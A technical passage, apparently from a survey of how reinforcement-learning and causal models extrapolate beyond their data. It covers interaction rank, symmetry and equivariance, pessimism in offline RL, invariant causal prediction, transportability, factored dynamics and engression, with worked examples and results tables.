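Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized. They point out that even two-layer neural networks cannot be guaranteed to extrapolate beyond the data without further assumptions about how the situation changes.

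Many outcomes depend on interactions that an additive model leaves out. Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, allow interactions among a limited number of variables at a time. A function f(x, y₁, …, y_W) has *interaction rank* K if it is a sum of functions that each depend on x and at most K − 1 of the y's. In a game, f can be an agent's reward, x its own action, and the y's the other agents' actions. With K = 1, the reward depends only on the agent's own action, and with K = 2, it is a sum of pairwise interactions between the agent and each of the others.

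Suppose a learned function has a mean squared error of ε on the data, and that no value of any variable becomes more than C times as likely in the new situation. The variables are independent of one another given x. For a general function, the error can grow to the order of C^(W+1) · ε. If the true and learned functions both have interaction rank K, Zhan and colleagues prove that the error is at most on the order of

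(2W)^(2(K−1)) · C^K · ε

With 50 agents, C = 2 and K = 2, the multiplier falls from about 10¹⁵ to about 38,000. With ten agents, the multiplier is 1,296, slightly worse than the general bound of 1,024, so the result helps mainly when there are many agents or a large shift. The result also requires a finite C, so every individual action still has to occur in the data.

A test of this idea used a simulated game with 50 agents, each choosing a number aᵢ between −1 and 1. Agent i's reward was aᵢ times the sum of all the agents' actions, divided by √50, plus noise. The data came from agents acting at random. At equilibrium, no agent gains by changing only its own policy. A pairwise reward model led to policies much closer to equilibrium than a model of the full joint action did, and a model that used only the agent's own action did worst.

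The failure follows from the reward formula. When the others act at random, their average contribution is zero, so the own-action model predicts about 0.14 for both aᵢ = 1 and aᵢ = −1. If the others all switch to 1, the true rewards are about 7.1 and −6.8. With a fixed dataset, an agent cannot correct its model by collecting new data as the others change.

Zhan and colleagues recommend the smallest interaction rank that can represent the true reward. It may not be possible to determine that rank from the data, since *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) constructs games of rank 1 and rank 2 with identical logged data.

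### Predicting combinations from one change at a time

Drug researchers often have plenty of data on single drugs and little on combinations. The 2-by-2 table could describe a response of 2 without treatment, 4 with drug A and 3 with drug B. The response to both drugs is 5 if their effects add and 6 if they multiply.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use the spread of the outcomes to decide between such answers. Their method, DExtrI, which they published in August 2026, assumes that

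Y = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ(βₖ · x + hₖ(ε))

where ε is random noise. The first sum is an additive model, and the second contains the interactions. The noise enters inside each nonlinear function gₖ, so it passes through the same curve as the drugs do and carries information about the curve's shape. Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen had used noise in this way for a single variable in *Engression* (2023).

Suppose the responses of 2, 4 and 3 typically vary by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The spread is proportional to the response, which suggests that g is exponential. The effects would then multiply, and the predicted response to the combination would be 6. If all three responses varied by 0.2, that would suggest that the effects add, and the prediction would be 5.

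Šola and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, unlimited data on one variable at a time determine the distribution of outcomes for every combination within the tested ranges. These assumptions include that the interaction part always increases with ε, and that each gₖ is a combination of exponentials and polynomials but not itself a polynomial. When there are several interactions, the noise must also enter them in sufficiently different ways.

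The conclusion depends on the assumption about where noise enters. Two drugs could have additive effects and measurement errors that grow with the response. Their single-drug data could look the same as in the multiplicative case, but the typical combined response would be 5.

Šola and colleagues trained DExtrI and four other methods on single-drug results from two cancer-drug screens and tested them on combinations. The O'Neil screen has 11,856 single-drug measurements and 358,560 combination measurements. ALMANAC has about 1.4 million single-drug measurements and 2 million combination measurements. The mean squared errors below are scaled so that the variance of the training responses is 1.

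| Method | O'Neil | ALMANAC |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Additive neural network | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Engression | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| Linear regression | 1.76 | 0.87 |

DExtrI's error was 38% below the additive network's on O'Neil and 12% above it on ALMANAC. Even the best errors are large, since a value of 1 means the typical error equals the standard deviation of the single-drug responses.

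DExtrI also predicted how well neural networks would perform when five training settings changed together, using only 39 results in which one setting changed at a time. It had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, though its lead on one was negligible. All four alternatives beat it on the eighth. The researchers attribute this to an unusually flat response, and they leave open how well the method works when its assumptions hold only approximately.

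### Features the agent has to learn from the same data

Low rank means something different in a *low-rank MDP*, which is a linear MDP whose features φ(s, a) the agent doesn't know. Each feature can depend jointly on the state and action, so the Q table can have any rank and the 2-by-2 argument doesn't apply. The agent has to learn which state-action pairs resemble each other before it can transfer anything between them.

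Learning the features from narrow data can hide gaps that known features would expose. Suppose the agent has tried actions A and B in three states, and action C only in the first:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| State 2 | 2 | 4 | ? |
| State 3 | 3 | 6 | ? |

The observations fit a rank-one table perfectly, and an agent that learns its features from them will predict 6 and 9 with a width of zero. But a second factor might affect only action C and be zero in state 1, in which case the missing entries could be anything. If the agent had known features that included this second factor, the width formula for linear models would have shown that the data put no limit on either entry.

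A pessimistic agent can avoid this false confidence by keeping every model that fits the data, as Uehara and Sun's agent does, if its model class includes models with the second factor. It still can't use the relative condition number to check its coverage, because that number depends on the true features.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove guarantees for learned features, but they also have to assume that the data cover the true features. They allow a table to have many factors whose strength declines gradually, whereas earlier results for missing blocks required exactly low rank or a sharp drop in strength. With ordinary one-stage fitting, their guarantee requires a fairly fast decline and learned features that are not close to redundant. A two-stage procedure removes both requirements, and its error goes to zero with enough data even when the decline is slow.

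Learning the right features does not make every new action predictable. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) considers experimental interventions whose shifts to hidden variables add together. Data on two interventions can be enough to recover their hidden effects and predict their combined effect, but not the effect of a third, untried intervention. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give a general criterion for when predictions extend to new conditions. When two models agree under every observed condition, some transformation relates their hidden variables. They agree under a new condition only if the same transformation also relates the changes that condition makes to those variables.

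## Symmetry: treating transformed states as already visited

Unlike an agent that assumes low rank, an agent that assumes a symmetry does not have to learn from its data which states and actions resemble each other. It assumes from the start that some transformation of the environment, such as a rotation, a reflection or a relabelling, changes nothing that matters, so whatever it observes in one state also holds in every transformed copy of that state.

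The distance between a visited state and its copy doesn't affect how exactly symmetry determines the copy's value. In the running example, a mirror at x = 500 would determine f(1000) as exactly as the mirror at x = 1 determines f(2). With only the mirror at x = 500, however, f(2) could still be anywhere between −10 and 10.

### Groups and orbits

Mathematicians describe a symmetry by a *group* of transformations. A group contains the transformation that does nothing, an inverse that undoes each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. The rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. The *orbit* of a point x is the set of points to which the group can move it:

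O(x) = {g·x : g in G}

Under the four rotations, the orbit of (3, 1) consists of (3, 1), (−1, 3), (−3, −1) and (1, −3).

A function is *invariant* if it has the same value throughout each orbit, so that f(g·x) = f(x). It is *equivariant* if transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). On a perfectly round hill, height is invariant under rotation about the summit, and the direction of steepest descent is equivariant because it rotates with the position.

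If f is invariant under the four rotations, an agent that has observed it throughout one quadrant can predict it exactly in the other three. But if the agent has observed only points within 5 units of the centre, the symmetry doesn't help it predict f farther out, because all the points in an orbit are the same distance from the centre. A larger group has larger orbits. Under all rotations, each orbit is a full circle, so observations along a single ray from the centre determine f at every point within the ray's length, rather than only along four rays as they do under the four rotations.

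Two modest symmetry assumptions can be very strong together, because a group contains every combination of its members. Suppose f in the running example has a mirror at x = 0 as well as at x = 1. Reflecting a point in one mirror and then the other moves it by 2, so f repeats with period 2, and the observations on [0, 1] determine it everywhere. For example, f(3) = f(−1) = f(1) = 1, which the mirror at x = 1 alone did not determine.

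### Symmetries of a decision process

In a Markov decision process, the transformation has to act on actions as well as states. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, require that

R(s, a) = R(g·s, g·a) and P(s′ | s, a) = P(g·s′ | g·s, g·a)

In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Mirroring the scene flips the signs of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and swaps the two pushes. If the agent has recorded what happens when it pushes right with the pole leaning right, it can predict what happens when it pushes left in the mirrored state, with the pole leaning left.

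Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, use a more general idea, the *MDP homomorphism*. This is a map from one decision process to another, usually smaller, that preserves rewards and transition probabilities. It sends each state s to σ(s) and, by a rule that can differ from state to state, each action a to α_s(a). The conditions are

R′(σ(s), α_s(a)) = R(s, a)

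P′(σ(s′) | σ(s), α_s(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all states s″ that the map merges with s′. In one of their examples, states A and B mirror each other across the diagonal of a square grid, and the goal lies on that diagonal. Going east from A is equivalent to going north from B, so the map merges A and B into one state and the two moves into one action. An earlier method compared only the same action in different states, so it could not shrink this grid at all.

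Ravindran and Barto prove that state-action pairs with the same image have the same optimal value. With one step left, the value is just the reward, which is the same for both pairs by the first condition. If the claim holds with n steps left, it also holds with n + 1, because both pairs give the same reward and lead to states of equal value with the same probabilities. An agent can therefore solve the smaller process and translate the solution back to the original.

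A symmetry may hold in only part of an environment. Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, describe a building with five similar rooms, each containing an object to collect. They find no useful way to shrink the whole problem, but the agent can learn one routine for fetching an object and leaving the room, then use it in every room.

### Effects on a pessimistic agent

Symmetry can eliminate some of the false models that trap a pessimistic agent. Suppose two rooms are mirror images, and the agent has often entered the right-hand room without harm but has never entered the left-hand one. A model that predicts zero reward forever after the agent enters the left-hand room fits all the data but violates the symmetry, so an agent that considers only symmetric models can rule it out. If the agent has entered neither room, a model in which both are fatal is symmetric and stays in the uncertainty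 set.

The agent's own policy may also keep it within the same orbits. In the linear system x′ = ax + bu, reversing the signs of x and u reverses the sign of x′, whatever a and b are. But if the agent follows the rule u = −0.4x, the mirror image of every observation also satisfies that rule, so the agent learns nothing new about b from the symmetry. An agent learns more from the symmetry when its behaviour is asymmetric. For example, if an agent always pushes right in CartPole, mirroring a push to the right with the pole leaning left gives a push to the left with the pole leaning right, which the agent has never tried.

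An agent that uses invariance to predict one-off rewards never predicts a reward higher than those it has already seen, because each prediction is a value from its own data. Invariance is more useful for choosing actions when the agent starts in a state it hasn't visited.

### Ways to impose a symmetry

With *data augmentation*, the designer adds transformed copies of each observation to the training data. Under the four rotations, 10 recorded trajectories become 40.

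An *equivariant network* satisfies the symmetry by construction, whatever its training data. van der Pol and colleagues build one layer by layer, by averaging a weight matrix W over the group:

S(W) = (1/|G|) · Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g

Here L_g transforms the layer's inputs and K_g its outputs. Suppose a CartPole layer multiplies the pole's angle by 3 to score pushing right and by 1 to score pushing left. Mirroring changes the sign of the angle and swaps the actions, which turns these weights into −1 and −3. Averaging the two versions gives 1 and −1, so the two scores always have equal size and opposite signs. Averaging the weights for all four CartPole inputs this way leaves the layer with four free weights instead of eight.

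Van der Pol and colleagues found that equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones in CartPole, a grid world and the video game Pong. In Pong, they also learned faster than networks trained on augmented data. Their advantage over ordinary networks was much smaller in the video game Breakout.

A single network trained on augmented data may still break the symmetry, especially at inputs unlike its training data. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that the average of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks does not break it. For simple networks, this average depends on how similar a new input is to each training input, and rotating both inputs leaves their similarity unchanged. Rotating the new input by 90° therefore has the same effect as rotating all the training inputs back by 90°. If the data contain all four rotations of each input,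 this only reorders them, so the prediction stays the same. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the result does not depend on infinite width. Gerken and Kessel also tested finite networks on a small physics problem. On inputs unlike the training data, large ensembles departed from invariance by about 0.8% and individual networks by 82%.

A *consistency loss* leaves the training data unchanged and adds a penalty, such as c · ‖q(s) − q(g·s)‖², when the agent's network q gives different outputs for a state s and its transformed copy g·s. The penalty doesn't depend on whether either output is correct.

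Someone still has to propose the symmetry. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran show in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* that finding one is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical up to relabelling. In *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021) check a proposed symmetry against recorded data, because augmenting the data with a false symmetry can do harm.

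### Training on only some of the rotations

An agent may have data from only a few rotations of an environment that is symmetric under all of them. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, study this with a task later called Rotational Reacher. A two-jointed robot arm, whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, has to bring its hand to a goal at the circle's centre. In the main version, the shoulder is at 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° during training and at any angle in the tests. The four training rotations form a *subgroup*, a smaller group inside the group of all rotations.

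The four training rotations don't connect a shoulder at 45° to any position in the data, so the agent has to generalize from the pattern it has seen. The paper measures how much of the full group G the subgroup B leaves uncovered by

κ = max over g in G of min over b in B of ‖g − b‖

For rotations of the plane that differ by an angle α, the norm is 2 sin(α/2). The returns below are for single networks that learned to copy a trained agent. All of them scored about 1.17 in training.

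| Training angles | Farthest test angle from training | κ | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.11 |

Averaging 100 networks trained on four angles raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.98.

### Symmetric and asymmetric pessimism

Some researchers have argued that an agent learning from a fixed dataset should be only as pessimistic as necessary, because pessimism can prevent generalization. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (July 2026) argued in *Generalization in offline RL* that pessimism does harm when its pattern breaks the environment's symmetry, not when it is strong.

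To study pessimism separately from the algorithms that produce it, they train a network to reproduce given value estimates Q̂, none of which exceeds the true optimal value Q*. The agent then picks the action with the highest output. The level of pessimism, η, is the largest difference between Q* and Q̂. Their theorems assume an infinitely wide network trained on the states an optimal policy visits in the training tasks. They also assume that choosing the highest Q̂ is optimal in those tasks, so pessimism never leads to a suboptimal action where the agent has data.

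Their first theorem assumes that the estimates are equal at all rotated copies of a state in the training data, and that the best action leads the others by a large enough margin. The agent will then, with high probability, act optimally at every angle, however large η is. The proof shows that each output at a new angle is within some error e of Q̂ at the matching training state, so the best action stays ahead if its lead is more than 2e. For example, with e = 0.1 and estimates of 1 and 0.7, the best action's output is at least 0.9 and the other's is at most 0.8.

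However, the proof has a gap. Its bound on e grows with the magnitude of the estimates in Q̂. To make the bound independent of η, Weltevrede and colleagues replace that magnitude with the magnitude of Q*, arguing that Q̂ is lower. But a lower value can have a greater magnitude, as −100 does compared with 1, so the required margin may still grow with η. The conclusion can still hold if the pessimism also increases the actual margin. Lowering the estimate for every inferior action by η adds η to the best action's margin, which is enough if 2e grows more slowly than η.

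The second theorem states that a mildly pessimistic Q̂ can generalize much worse than an extremely pessimistic symmetric one. Its proof uses an agent that starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 ends the episode and pays a reward, say 1. Actions 2 and 3 pay nothing and leave the agent where it is, so with a discount factor of 0.9 their true value is 0.9 everywhere. With η = 1, the asymmetric estimates are:

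| Start | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Action 1 has the highest estimate at all four starts. If we plot the estimates for actions 2 and 3 against each other, they form the corners of a square, and each quarter turn of the start moves to the next corner. A network that continues this pattern follows the circle through the corners, which at 45° gives 0.4 for action 2 and about 1.11 for action 3. The agent then picks action 3, stays where it is, and picks it again forever. Although no training estimate was above the true value, the prediction at 45° is. (The proof that a network follows this pattern closely enough relies on the same step about the magnitude of Q̂.)

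Weltevrede and colleagues also tested the idea in Rotational Reacher with ordinary finite networks. They trained an agent at one angle to estimate the values of nine actions, and used the same estimates at the other three angles. For symmetric pessimism, they subtracted η from the value of every action except the best. For asymmetric pessimism, they subtracted only 0.01 from those values, but also varied two of them between training angles, as in the example above. The table gives the average return over 50 runs, out of a maximum of about 1.

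| Pessimism | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric, test | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, test | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism ten times as large as the maximum return did no harm. The asymmetric result at η = 10 is hard to interpret because the agent already failed in training, and the theorem assumes that it succeeds there. At η = 1 both agents were perfect in training, but the symmetric agent scored 0.99 in the tests and the asymmetric agent scored 0.68. The symmetric version also gave the best action a much larger lead over all eight others, which probably explains why its test return rose from 0.76 to 0.99. The asymmetric agent's fall from 0.76 to 0.68 is therefore a better measure of the effect of breaking the symmetry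 than the gap between the two agents.

### How uneven data break a symmetry

Outside such experiments, how pessimistic an agent is about each state depends on what the data cover. Suppose an agent subtracts 1/√n from its estimate for an action with n records. An action worth 1 at every angle has 100 records at 0° but only 4 at 90°, perhaps because different people operated the robot, so its lower bounds are 0.9 and 0.5. If the agent pools the records across the orbit, both states have 104 records and a bound of about 0.90. An agent that takes the worst case over symmetric models also gets equal bounds, because every model in its uncertainty set gives the two states the same value.

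Weltevrede and colleagues recommend a consistency loss for this problem because it prioritizes symmetry over accuracy. They compared it with augmentation in two standard algorithms, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL). Each agent had ten trajectories from a single angle and used the four rotations to generalize. The expert data came from a trained agent, the poor data came from the same agent acting randomly 60% of the time, and the mixed data were half of each.

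| Algorithm and data | No symmetry | Augmentation | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, poor | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both ways of imposing the symmetry greatly improved the test return. With mixed or poor data, the consistency loss was much better than augmentation for IQL but little or no better for CQL. The researchers tuned the strength of the consistency loss, while augmentation used settings they had tuned for the plain algorithm. Because all the data came from one angle, the experiment doesn't test what happens when coverage differs between angles.

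The benefit also depends on which part of the agent has the symmetry. IQL trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. Augmenting the data only for the value network brought no improvement, because the action network still learned only from the original angle. Applying the consistency loss to the action network's last hidden layer, instead of its output, did about as well as augmentation, although the final layer could still break the symmetry.

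## Causal invariance: mechanisms that stay the same under new policies

Researchers in causal inference describe the environment as a collection of mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes. They assume that a new policy replaces only the mechanism that picks the agent's actions. The new policy leads to different states, but what the agent has learned about the other mechanisms still applies there.

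The definition of a Markov decision process already includes a version of this assumption, since the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) do not depend on the policy. The causal version adds to this when the agent must choose which variables to predict from or can split one large transition rule into many small ones.

### Mechanisms and interventions

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define a *structural causal model*. It has background variables u, which the model leaves unexplained and which follow some probability distribution, and observed variables, each with a function

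vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, u)

where paᵢ are the variable's direct causes, or *parents*. Each function is a *mechanism*. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), deletes the function for X, sets X to x instead, and leaves every other function as it was.

Suppose X is the warmth that a heater adds to a room, Y is the room's temperature, and Z is a thermometer's reading, each in degrees above or below its average:

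X = u_X, Y = X + u_Y, Z = Y + u_Z

The background variables are independent, with variances 1, 1 and 0.5. Under these conditions, the thermometer predicts the temperature better than the heater does. The best prediction from Z is 0.8Z, with a mean squared error of 0.4, while the best prediction from X is X itself, with an error of 1.

Now suppose a new policy warms the thermometer directly and holds it at Z = 10. The old rule predicts a room temperature of 8, but the room is no warmer than before, because Z does not appear in the function for Y. The rule's mean squared error rises from 0.4 to 66, while that of the prediction from X stays at 1.

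### Finding causes by what stays constant

An agent that doesn't know the functions can look for predictors whose relation to Y stays the same when conditions change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that the agent has data from several environments, such as different policies or settings, and that nobody has intervened on Y itself. The relation between Y and its direct causes is then the same in all of them. Their method has three steps:

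1. For every set of candidate predictors, including the empty set, test whether the regression coefficients and the size of the errors are the same in every environment.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Name as causes only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

Suppose that in a second environment the heater's output varies more, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. With unlimited data, the tests give:

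| Predictors | Coefficients and error, first environment | Second environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 | fails |
| Z | 0.80, error 0.40 | 0.91, error 0.45 | fails |
| X | 1, error 1 | 1, error 1 | passes |
| X and Z | 0.33 and 0.67, error 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.67, error 0.33 | passes |

Only X appears in both remaining sets, so the method correctly identifies the heater as a cause and excludes the thermometer. The pair passes because nobody has tampered with the thermometer yet.

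The heater's effect is still uncertain, since its coefficient is 1 in one remaining set and 0.33 in the other. If the heater adds 10 degrees while someone holds the thermometer at 0, the two models predict 10 and 3.3, a range 6.7 degrees wide. A third environment with a less accurate thermometer would change the pair's coefficients, ruling out the pair and leaving only the correct value.

If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the method selects a false cause with probability at most α. It selects only variables that appear in every set the tests don't reject, so it can select a false cause only if the test rejects the true set of causes.

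The method often identifies no causes. An agent with data from only one environment has nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and no variable appears in every set that passes. The same happens if only the thermometer changes, because the temperature's distribution stays the same. The agent does not need to know which variables a new environment affects, but some of the changes must affect the causes of Y. Peters and colleagues mostly assume that no hidden variable influences both Y and its predictors. Testing every set also takes a lot of computation, since 20 candidates give more than a million sets.

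### Moving results between populations

Sometimes the population changes as well as the policy. Pearl and Bareinboim study *transportability*, which is about when an experimental result can be applied to a population that researchers can only observe. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and complain that the usual literature lists threats to such inferences but seldom gives conditions that would justify them.

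Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment works for 10% of younger patients and 50% of older ones. If 30% of the city's patients are older, it works for 22% overall. In New York, 60% are older. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, the New York figure is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

where z is the age group, the sum runs over age groups, and the asterisk marks New York. This gives 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%.

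Suppose the trial recorded scores on a language test instead of age, and New Yorkers score higher. If they learn the language younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the right answer is still the original 22%. If the mix of ages differs, the researcher may have to reweight by test score. Both explanations can fit the same data on treatment, outcome and scores, so the researcher has to know which mechanism differs between the cities.

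Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Omitting an arrow assumes that the two populations share that mechanism. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical test that determines, for any selection diagram, whether a result transfers. For an agent that observes its whole state and changes only its policy, the only extra arrow points to the action, so all other mechanisms transfer. With an extra arrow into every variable, the experiment would add nothing to what the researcher could learn by observing New York alone.

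### Coverage of one mechanism at a time

In a *factored* environment, each state variable has its own mechanism with only a few parents:

P(s′ | s, a) = Π Pᵢ(s′ᵢ | paᵢ, a)

where the product runs over the variables. Suppose there are ten on-off variables with two parents each. Two parents can take four combinations of values, so for each action the agent has 40 local cases to learn instead of 1,024 joint states.

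A single visit shows ten of these cases. Without noise, six well-chosen states are enough to show them all. Every variable is off in one state. Each variable is on in three of the other five, and no two variables are on in the same three. Any two variables therefore take all four combinations of on and off across the six states. Unlike an additive model, this approach does not restrict how a mechanism combines its parents.

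Uehara and Sun define a coverage coefficient for this case:

C_local = max over i, p and a of d^π(paᵢ = p, a) / d^D(paᵢ = p, a)

The local coefficient, C_local, compares how often the parents of one variable take the values p under the new policy and in the data. Suppose there are ten variables, each either on or off and each with two parents. The data are spread evenly over every joint state except the one with all ten variables on, which never occurs, and the new policy spends all its time in that state. If the policy picks actions as often as they occur in the data, the usual coefficient C_π is infinite, but C_local is about 4, because any given pair of parents is on together in about a quarter of the data. Uehara and Sun show that the local coefficient is never larger than the usual one.

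Their error bound also depends on how many probabilities the agent has to estimate. If the data covered all 1,024 states evenly, the bound for the factored model would be about 580 times tighter than the bound for a model that treats every joint state separately, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent without the factored structure would need more than 300,000 times as much data to match it. This advantage requires the agent to know the parents of each variable, and it disappears if a variable has ten parents, since that variable then has 1,024 local cases.

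Factored structure also rules out some of the false models that trap a pessimistic agent. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, these models predict that an unprecedented event will end all reward. No factored model that fits the data can predict this if the event is a new combination of familiar local cases and the reward also has few parents. If the event gives some mechanism an input it has never had, a factored model can fit the data and still make the false prediction.

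### Recombining recorded experience

Few environments have a fixed graph with so few arrows. Any ball on a billiard table can hit any other, so a graph that holds for the whole game needs an arrow between every pair. But at most moments, few balls are touching. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) uses this temporary independence in a method called CoDA. CoDA takes two recorded transitions in which some object moves independently of the rest and swaps that object's motion between them. It can form nᵐ combinations from n records with m independent parts, or a million from 100 records with three parts. It discards any combination in which the objects would interact, because neither record shows the result of that interaction.

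CoDA can swap only parts that have no parents in common. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction by learning a model of each mechanism. It generates artificial states in which every set of parents takes values that occur in the data, and uses the learned mechanisms to predict what happens next. An ordinary algorithm is then trained on the generated data. This training is necessary because long-run values rarely split up as neatly as the dynamics do. For example, two billiard balls may be moving independently now, but the best shot depends on whether they will collide later.

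One of their tests used a simulated robot that sweeps boxes across a table using a hook. In every recorded trajectory, the robot swept exactly one of two boxes to the side. The new task was to get both boxes to the same side. The table shows the success rates of two standard algorithms for learning from fixed data, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
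| With generated data | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| With generated data, rebalanced for the new task | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| Same, but from a model without factored structure | 15.3% | 26.0% |

The researchers supplied the causal structure, and they rebalanced the data because they knew the new task depended on the positions of both boxes. Even so, the last two rows compare the two kinds of model fairly, since both had that help.

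Accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to which model to use, as a simpler navigation task shows. On the recorded data, the model without factored structure had a lower mean squared error than the factored model (0.0014 against 0.0023). On new combinations of familiar inputs, its error was higher (0.0095 against 0.0033).

Pitis and colleagues argue that factored structure still reduces the data needed exponentially when that structure varies from place to place. Their argument depends on the number of different patterns of influence among k factors, which they count as k · 2ᵏ. But each of the k² possible influences can be present or absent, so there are 2 to the power k² possible patterns. For ten factors, that is about 10³⁰ patterns, whereas their formula gives about 10,000. The saving is therefore large only in environments where few of these patterns occur.

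### Inputs that a mechanism has never received

Invariance implies that a mechanism will respond to a given input under a new policy as it did under the old one, but it does not determine the response to an input that never occurred. In the running example, suppose f is a mechanism and x is its only parent. The agent can be certain that f will stay the same under every policy and still know only that f(2) lies between −10 and 10. The transport formula has the same limit. If New York has patients over 90 and the Los Angeles trial had none, the researcher has no result for that age group to reweight.

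The navigation task shows the effect of this gap. The factored model's error was 0.0203 on randomly drawn states and actions, many of them unlike anything in the data. This was about six times its error on new combinations of familiar inputs.

### Noise that reaches beyond the data

Some researchers close the gap with an assumption about where randomness enters, as DExtrI does for drug combinations. Suppose the agent aims for a position x between 0 and 1 but lands at x + η, where the slip η is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. It sees the reward g(x + η) but not where it landed. Assume that g always increases, and let the truth be the bent line from the running example with c = 1, so that g(2) = 3. The agent can work this out from the spread of its rewards:

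1. Half of all slips are positive and g increases, so the median reward when aiming for x is g(x). This gives g(x) = x on [0, 1].
2. When the agent aims for 0, the 90th percentile of its reward is 0.8. Since g(0.8) = 0.8, the 90th percentile of the slip is 0.8.
3. When it aims for 1, the 90th percentile of its reward must therefore be g(1.8). The agent observes 2.6, so g(1.8) = 2.6.

Doing the same for every percentile determines g all the way to x = 2.

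This would not work if the agent landed exactly where it aimed and the noise were measurement error, so that Y = g(x) + η. The 90th percentile of Y at x = 1 would then be 1.8 regardless of g's values beyond x = 1.

In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen prove a general version of this result for symmetric noise added to the input before an increasing, nonlinear g is applied. The distribution of outcomes determines g up to the edge of the data plus the largest possible slip. Predictions beyond that point need other assumptions. If g also has a slope of at most 2, the possible values of g(3) span a range of width 2, compared with 4 for an agent that uses only the median reward. If the noise has no upper limit, the distribution determines g everywhere in theory, but large slips are rare. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, only about one observation in 740 at the edge of the data lands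 3 or more units beyond it.

The agent has to fit the whole distribution of outcomes, because fitting only the average discards the information in the spread. Engression does this by training a neural network to produce random outcomes that resemble the recorded ones.

An agent can get this evidence without deciding to explore. A pessimistic agent that never aims beyond x = 1 still learns g(2) from the times it slips and lands near x = 2. But it can't learn g(2) without those landings, so the method doesn't help with a state that the agent must not enter even by accident.

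If the noise enters after the nonlinearity, engression gives a definite answer that can be wrong. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic curve observed at only two points and find that the method converges to the straight line through them. For example, if Y = x + x² plus a small measurement error, and the data come from x = 1 and x = 2, the method approaches the line 4x − 2. This line predicts 14 at x = 4, where the true average is 20.

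### Extrapolating to new actions

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study an action A that affects an outcome Y through an intermediate variable Z:

Z = M·A + V, Y = ℓ(Z) + U

Here M is an unknown matrix, ℓ is an unknown, possibly nonlinear function, and V and U are noise terms that may be related. They prove that predicting Y directly from A is not enough outside the tested range, because two such models can give the same average outcome for every tested action but different averages for untested ones. If the agent also observes Z, it can use the variation that V produces.

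Suppose a drone has received commands A between 0 and 1. Its speed is Z = 2A + V, where V is the effect of gusts and has a standard deviation of 1, and its average energy use at command A is the average of Z². Gusts may also raise energy use directly, which would make U depend on V. To predict the energy use at A = 2, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Regress speed on command to find the coefficient 2.
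2. Subtract 2A from each recorded speed to recover V.
3. Fit energy use as a function of Z plus a separate function of V. The separate function accounts for the direct effect of gusts.
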